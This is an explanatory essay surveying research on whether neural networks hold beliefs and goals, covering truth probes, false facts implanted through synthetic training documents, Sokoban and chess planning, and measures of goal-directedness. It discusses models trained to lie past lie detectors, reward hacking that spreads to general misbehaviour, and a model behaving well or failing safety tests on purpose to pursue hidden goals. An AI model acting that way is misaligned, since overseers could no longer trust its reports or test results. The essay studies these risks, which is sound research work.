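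Balcells and colleagues fitted their map to the credences, not to the output they hoped to produce. This makes their result better evidence than a successful swap under a map trained to make swaps succeed, which is how parasite features arise. But the probabilities of the next letter are a linear function of the credences, so changing the credences generally changes those probabilities too, and the whole effect might come from them. Balcells and colleagues also changed the credences in ways that left the next-letter probabilities alone. They could still detect the change in later layers, but they don't know whether it affects later predictions. The models' outputs were less impressive than their activations. The largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters.

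### Four criteria for language models

Nobody can calculate what an ideal reader of the internet would believe about ordinary facts. It is also hard to infer a language model's credences from its choices, because the model can't collect winnings from a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, which marks a sentence as true or false and which the model then uses to produce its output.

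Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Similarly, people track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce, which is what evolution rewarded. Some critics think the search for beliefs is hopeless because a language model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it.

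They give four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about plain matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise it can't help to explain why the model does so well. Once we have a reliable method, we can look for false beliefs too.
- **Coherence.** If "Paris is in France" counts as true, "Paris is not in France" should count as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the verdict. Without this, we couldn't say what the model's view is.
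- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work for cities, numbers and job candidates. We need this if we want to find out what a model believes about questions to which we don't know the answer.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. Activations can contain information that has no effect.

No criterion is enough by itself. We can test accuracy only on settled facts, where "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" apply to the same statements. Coherence doesn't distinguish the two either, and a description of an imaginary world can also be perfectly coherent.

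### What truth probes have found

The early probes did not give coherent results. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test statements contained no negations. When they added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A method by Burns and others, which was based on coherence instead of accuracy, was similarly fragile.

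Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) help explain this failure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a separate probe on each of the 32 layers of a Llama model, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. From the fourth layer on, the probes scored almost 1 on statements like these. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, because they nearly always ranked the false statement above the true one. We would expect this if the early layers represent whether the city is in the country, whatever the rest of the sentence says. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that worked on both kinds of statement.

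Newer checks also compare probes with guesses based on the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this test to probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a method that used only the words scored 0.49. Yet probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 in one model and 0.55 in a bigger one.

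Training on negations as well helps a lot. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction to statements about cities and translations, along with their negations, and applied it unchanged in 15 models. In each model, it ranked true statements above false ones at least 94% of the time. It was less reliable for judging individual statements. With the threshold set so that only 1% of false statements passed as true, only half of the true ones passed in a typical model.

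Uniformity is still limited. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction that carried the information, and for simple facts the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. The models had at most nine billion weights, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions. Some probes may therefore have failed because the model had no belief to detect.

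Uniformity and use may also conflict. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found directions that separate truth from falsehood across many domains, but changing activations along them affected behaviour less than changing them along directions specific to one domain. One possible explanation is that the model uses only the domain-specific directions, and the general one is a blend of them. If so, a general probe could still be useful for monitoring a model, but it would not measure what guides the model's answers.

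### Implanting a false fact

Another way to study belief is to create one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed the fact was true, and then trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also stated each fact in a persuasive prompt, and tried editing the weights that seemed to store the original fact.

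One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The trained model used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Merely learning to repeat a sentence should have had little effect on these tasks. Similarly, a false law of gravity affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Putting the false facts in the prompt affected other tasks about as widely, but editing the weights directly mostly did not.

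Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a fact through either prompting or training. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave the fact up, while the trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. A reasoning model kept its implanted facts through as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and models that had reached a conclusion early seldom reversed it.

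The probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Belief in the most absurd facts was fragile. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the model, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated just before. The later events are weaker evidence of belief than they seem, because the model already treated them as plausible,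 so training had little to change. The probes' successes are also ambiguous, because one probe partly relied on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The model might therefore represent an implanted fact as unusual without disbelieving it.

A prompt can't yet make a model believe a false fact as firmly as training on documents about that fact can. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents that assumed whatever fact appeared in a tagged part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave way more under repeated objections than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

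Further training is a harder test, because a belief should affect what someone learns next. Models that learn to exploit flaws in their scoring can become badly behaved in general, but telling them during this training that such exploits are acceptable prevents the wider effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) instead trained models beforehand on documents that presented the exploits as acceptable. The models then spoke well of exploits and approved more of their own, but they still became badly behaved in general once they had learned to exploit flaws. The documents could steer later learning when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. This result may not apply to beliefs about plain facts, such as an oven temperature, because whether an exploit is acceptable is not a plain fact.

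### Whose belief is it?

Looking for beliefs in a language model raises a difficulty that does not arise with a thermostat or a mouse, because the model learns to continue texts by many different people and has to represent what those people think. If a direction separates true statements from false ones in an encyclopedia, it may represent the facts, but it may equally represent the author's beliefs, because encyclopedia authors are mostly right. In a story or a conversation, it may represent what the current speaker believes.

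These possibilities differ when people are wrong or dishonest. Consider the false statement "this tonic cures gout" in four texts.

| Text | Is it true? | Does the author believe it? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet by a sincere believer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sceptical doctor, quoted in that leaflet | No | Yes | No | No |
| A sincere salesman in a novel by a chemist | No | No | Yes | Yes |
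| A fraudulent salesman in the same novel | No | No | No | Yes |

A probe that responds to facts should give the same answer in all four cases, if the model knows the tonic is useless. The answers of a probe for one of the other three should match its own column. We would need many such texts, including some about true statements, to be sure which column a probe matches.

Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary truth probes don't simply follow the first column. The probes classified false facts as true when a prompt supplied them, even though the prompted model abandoned them under pressure. The probes seem to have tracked something closer to "true for the purposes of this conversation". Poulis and colleagues mention a similar finding by Schouten and others, that adding a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. That finding is ambiguous, since a person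 who accepted the premise might also change their mind about the statement.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested the difference between believing and asserting more directly by training 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed. The models' written reasoning revealed the hidden beliefs, which also carried over to new tasks. Four lie detectors had worked on models prompted to lie, and had worked better on more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, the two detectors based on activations and the one based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a judge that read the written reasoning, still scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to verify the beliefs.

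Interventions could help show whether a representation holds the model's own information or one character's belief, which probes can't do. If it holds the model's own information about the tonic, changing it should affect the doctor's warnings, the chemist's narration and the model's answers to a plain question. If it holds only one character's belief, the change should affect only that character. Changing what the fraudulent salesman believes might not alter his sales talk, but it should make him take the tonic when he has gout. Slocum and colleagues' control comes closest to this so far. They told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that a false fact was true, and it did well on direct questions but poorly when they also asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. The models trained on the documents were therefore doing something other than pretending.

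### Whether to call it belief

The case for saying that a network has beliefs is strongest for facts like the baking temperature. Attributing a single belief to the model predicts what it will write in oven code, in a budget and in an argument with an opponent. Nobody could have made those predictions by assuming that the model had memorised a sentence. The results on hidden Markov models also show that networks can hold graded credences and revise them roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, and that changing the representations of these credences changes what the network predicts.

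The case against is that models often show some of the features we expect of a single belief without the others. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of earlier work on implanted facts, argues that language models have no crisp beliefs to check, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. It therefore treats finding better measures of those tendencies as the main problem. The model with the false law of gravity fits this description, since it relied on the law in one setting and rejected it in another. So do Jose and Stastny's models, whose stated approval of exploits did not affect their later learning as intended.

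People are inconsistent too. If a student used a formula in an exam but rejected it in discussion, we would hesitate to say simply that the student believes it. We would describe when the student relies on it and when not. That seems the right way to describe the gravity model too, and it gives us predictions we can check. For the cake model, "it believes that cakes bake at 450 °F" is shorter than such a description and predicts nearly as much. But this holds only for the settings that Slocum and colleagues tried, and the model might give another temperature when playing a baker from 1950.

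## Looking for planning and goals inside trained networks

Finding a belief in a network doesn't tell us whether the network has a goal, because a model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F can use that belief in any task someone gives it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. At the time, nobody could point to a trained network that acted in an environment and fitted the definition. The best evidence since then comes from the puzzle game Sokoban and from chess. A plan in either game is a sequence of moves, so researchers know what they are looking for.

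### Plans in a puzzle game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the rules or method of planning. Even so, the network solves more puzzles when researchers make it stand still for a few steps before it moves, possibly because it uses those steps to plan.

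Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict whether a box would later leave a given square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes predicted how the player would next enter the square. Each probe read only one layer's 32 activations for that square, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. These probes did far better than probes that read the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

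The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. While the network stood still, the decoded routes became better predictions of its later actions. In some puzzles, the network started with a blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest, because it consists largely of such examples.

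To test whether the network acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels that it could solve by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, a pattern pointing along it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

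| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, random pattern | Box takes the long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns redirected the player about 30% of the time, and some worked much better than others, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to redirect it. This makes the 56% figure for boxes in the first layer less impressive. The third layer's 81% against 4% is hard to explain unless the network uses the decoded routes. Bush and colleagues also fitted their probes to the network's future moves, not to the success of the interventions, so the worry about parasite features applies less here.

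Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network stores many grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In some of these, the "path channels", a high number means that a box on that square will go in the channel's direction, such as right or down. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves lowered the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

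Taufeeque and colleagues could then see in the weights how the network builds a route. Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network first marks squares next to the box and the target. In each round, one set of weights extends a rightward path one square to the right and a downward path one square down, and a weaker set lets paths turn. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

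### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network guides a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. A player who doesn't foresee the rook's move has little reason to give up the knight.

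The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed a position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original. The square where the rook would later land was unusually important. Overwriting its activations in the tenth of the network's 15 layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role had an average effect equivalent to a cut to about 37%.

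A probe predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. One experiment is evidence against the explanation that it does so by recognising a familiar pattern, as a player may know a standard combination by heart. Some of the network's attention heads link squares that a rook could move between, and others do the same for knights or bishops. When the future move was a rook move, blocking information from its landing square in the rook heads had a large effect in 60% of puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to compute what the rook would do from that square.

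Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues would call search but did not test. Cruz used 609 puzzles that each have two about equally good lines. Disrupting the landing square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it weighs them against each other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. But some components responded mainly to positions that lead to checkmate, and Cruz accepts that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or has learned very sophisticated pattern matching.

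### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at some intermediate layer but ended up choosing another. Almost half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, the look-ahead was working much as usual. The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles its estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

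The last layers seem to favour safe moves, and 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, a much larger improvement than random changes produced.

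The training objective didn't require this caution. Leela's network learns to match the results of a long search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the winning move. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that works well in ordinary games.

### Whether these networks optimise

The Sokoban network and its puzzle form an optimising system by Flint's definition, because they reach the same arrangement from many starting points. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network planning even in levels where walls appear and disappear during play. Positions with a box stuck in a corner lie outside the basin of attraction, because the network can't get the box out. The network also fits the search part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition well, since it develops several routes, drops blocked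 ones and chooses among the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimiser, and that mesa-optimisers therefore exist among networks that act in an environment.

It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. Training deducted 0.1 from its reward for every step, which should make it prefer short routes. It does prefer them, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network takes short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its preference is a by-product of how the search runs, much as the square-root program works towards its objective without using the line of code that defines it. However, targets raise the numbers in the path channels and obstacles lower them, so these numbers work somewhat like scores. That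 seems enough to call the network an optimiser, but we couldn't learn its whole objective from those scores.

Definitions of optimisation based on internal structure and those based on results can disagree about the same chess position. On a forgotten puzzle, the network contains a look-ahead that finds the winning move and an evaluation that scores it above the alternatives, which is most of what Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. But a researcher judging by results would see the network miss a checkmate. The look-ahead is only one of several influences on the output, so its presence doesn't guarantee that the network plays the move it finds.

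Search and heuristics also overlap. The weights that build Sokoban routes implement simple rules, such as extending a route in the same direction and abandoning it at a wall. Each rule is a heuristic, and together they carry out a search. Search differs more clearly from retrieving a stored answer, because it builds candidates for a new position, discards some of them, and usually does better with more time. The Sokoban network does all of this. Leela's network has a fixed number of layers and processes each position once, so nobody can test whether more time would help, and the evidence that it discards lines is indirect. We can be fairly confident that it looks ahead, but less confident that it searches.

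### Scoring goals from behaviour

Language models are far larger than these networks, and researchers have mostly tried to measure their goals from the outside. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores a system by how much better we can predict its actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing. The models of behaviour it uses give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they choose the best action more and more reliably. For a single decision,

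score = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln(probability the model gives the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of actions)].

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

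In a small grid world with a cliff, the score fell as the system's actions became more random. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to four, because more ways of behaving would then reach it by luck. But when they had the algorithm search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares and its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching just those.

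We can construct a goal to fit any predictable system, so scoring a language model on how well it pursues the text it writes would tell us little. We therefore have to specify which goals are candidates, or at least which variables a goal could be about. If we leave out the variable the system is steering, the score may be misleadingly low.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no list of candidate goals can be fine-grained enough. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or only to claim it. We can always add another condition to any goal we name. They conclude that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system, so it isn't an objective measure of goal-directedness. We can test any single distinction, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but we would never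 run out of distinctions to test. The argument seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because how well a goal predicts behaviour is a matter of fact once someone has named the goal, the variables and the setting.

They also point out that this approach assumes that nothing around the agent reacts. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the other's best move depends on whether it recognises the bluff. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

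### Effort and ability

A low score can also mean that a system is clumsy, not that it is indifferent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result if it used its full abilities − random result).

In one task, a model is given up to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it should measure each block several times. To find out how well the model can measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the tower it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average,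 the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

The models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. All of them measured less when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of the model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below its ability.

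These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with careful measuring. The formula doesn't distinguish between a model that stops measuring the blocks from lack of effort and one that stops to keep its answer short.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ambiguity. The researchers had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids described in text. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17%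 of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time.

The model may have acquired a preference for keys, or it may have treated this key as useful because the prompt explained what keys and doors do. The behaviour fits both explanations, just as the behaviour of Levine's drone fits either a harmful goal or a faulty map. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of the grid that included the model's own position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, which suggests that some of its mistakes came from the map and not from a different goal, but this doesn't establish what the model took the key to be for.

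### Which steps of the risk argument need an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could produce an optimiser that has its own objective, does well during training and pursues something else afterwards. Their argument has several steps, which don't all require the same kind of optimisation.

| Step | What the network must be like |
|---|---|
| Good results in training leave open what the network does in new conditions | Neither an optimiser by its inner workings nor one by its behaviour |
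| In new conditions, it skilfully brings about an outcome that its designers didn't want | It robustly pursues an outcome |
| It keeps doing so when people try to stop or correct it | It robustly pursues an outcome, even when people get in the way |
| It behaves well while people test it, because it predicts that this will let it pursue the outcome later | It compares plans by their predicted consequences |
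| The outcome is harmful | Neither |

Any learned system can behave differently in new conditions, whether or not it has a goal. For example, Leela plays cautiously, which works in ordinary games but fails when a puzzle requires a sacrifice. The language model's bias towards useless keys may be another example. Neither behaviour requires a hidden objective, but similar behaviour could cause harm in a system that controlled something important.

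A network can skilfully pursue the wrong outcome without an inner search, though it needs more than a bad habit. For example, a guided missile that steers by a formula can lock onto the wrong aircraft and follow it as it turns. Flint's definition covers this danger better than Hubinger and colleagues' does. But the missile can correct only for the turns its formula covers. If someone jams its sensor, it won't find another way to hit the aircraft, whereas a system that searches might.

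Good behaviour as a tactic depends most on inner search. One reason Arghal and colleagues give for looking inside models is that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, when that serves those goals. A network could also learn a simple rule to behave well whenever it recognises a test, without predicting anything, but we would expect this only if training had rewarded the rule. The claim that a network might adopt the tactic unprompted assumes that it works out what would happen if it didn't.

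Everitt and colleagues treat excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI system using unsafe means to reach a long-term goal, and they list deception, power-seeking and sycophancy among the dangers. Sycophancy doesn't seem to belong with the others, because a model that people reward for flattering them can learn to flatter without searching for anything or pursuing any outcome beyond the conversation.

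The Sokoban network is evidence that training can produce an inner search that doesn't exactly follow the training reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign because the network still tends to choose short routes. The network doesn't work towards an outcome its designers would object to, and it can't represent its own training. The experiments therefore support one part of the argument but don't show the danger itself.

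### Assessing risk without defining agency

We could instead ask only what a system can do and how often it does harm. A tester can count a model's unauthorised file deletions without deciding whether the model is an agent. Levine's example of time horizons works the same way. This approach avoids disputes about search, explicit objectives and candidate goals, and it may be all we need for sycophancy or faulty maps. Everitt and colleagues themselves wonder whether language models are best understood as agents at all.

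But a count of failures covers only the conditions that somebody tested. Hubinger and colleagues' maze network might reach the red door in a thousand mazes out of a thousand, but we couldn't predict from that record alone what it would do if the doors were blue. We would also need a hypothesis about what it is heading for. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes a similar point about its own score, which shows only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions measured. A goal that merely correlates with the real one, as redness correlates with doors in the mazes, can score just as well as long as both goals predict the same behaviour.

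An engineer can extrapolate from tests of a valve because we know from physics which conditions affect it. For a system that adapts its behaviour, an account of its goals provides some of the same basis for extrapolation. The account needn't define agency. In the maze example, it is enough to name two candidate goals, doors and red things, and test the system in a maze where they lead to different places. Testing is harder if the system may recognise a test and behave differently, since more tests of the same kind would all give the same reassuring result. Evidence from inside the network could help there, but it has to cover how the network arrives at its final output, because someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would have predicted the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle.
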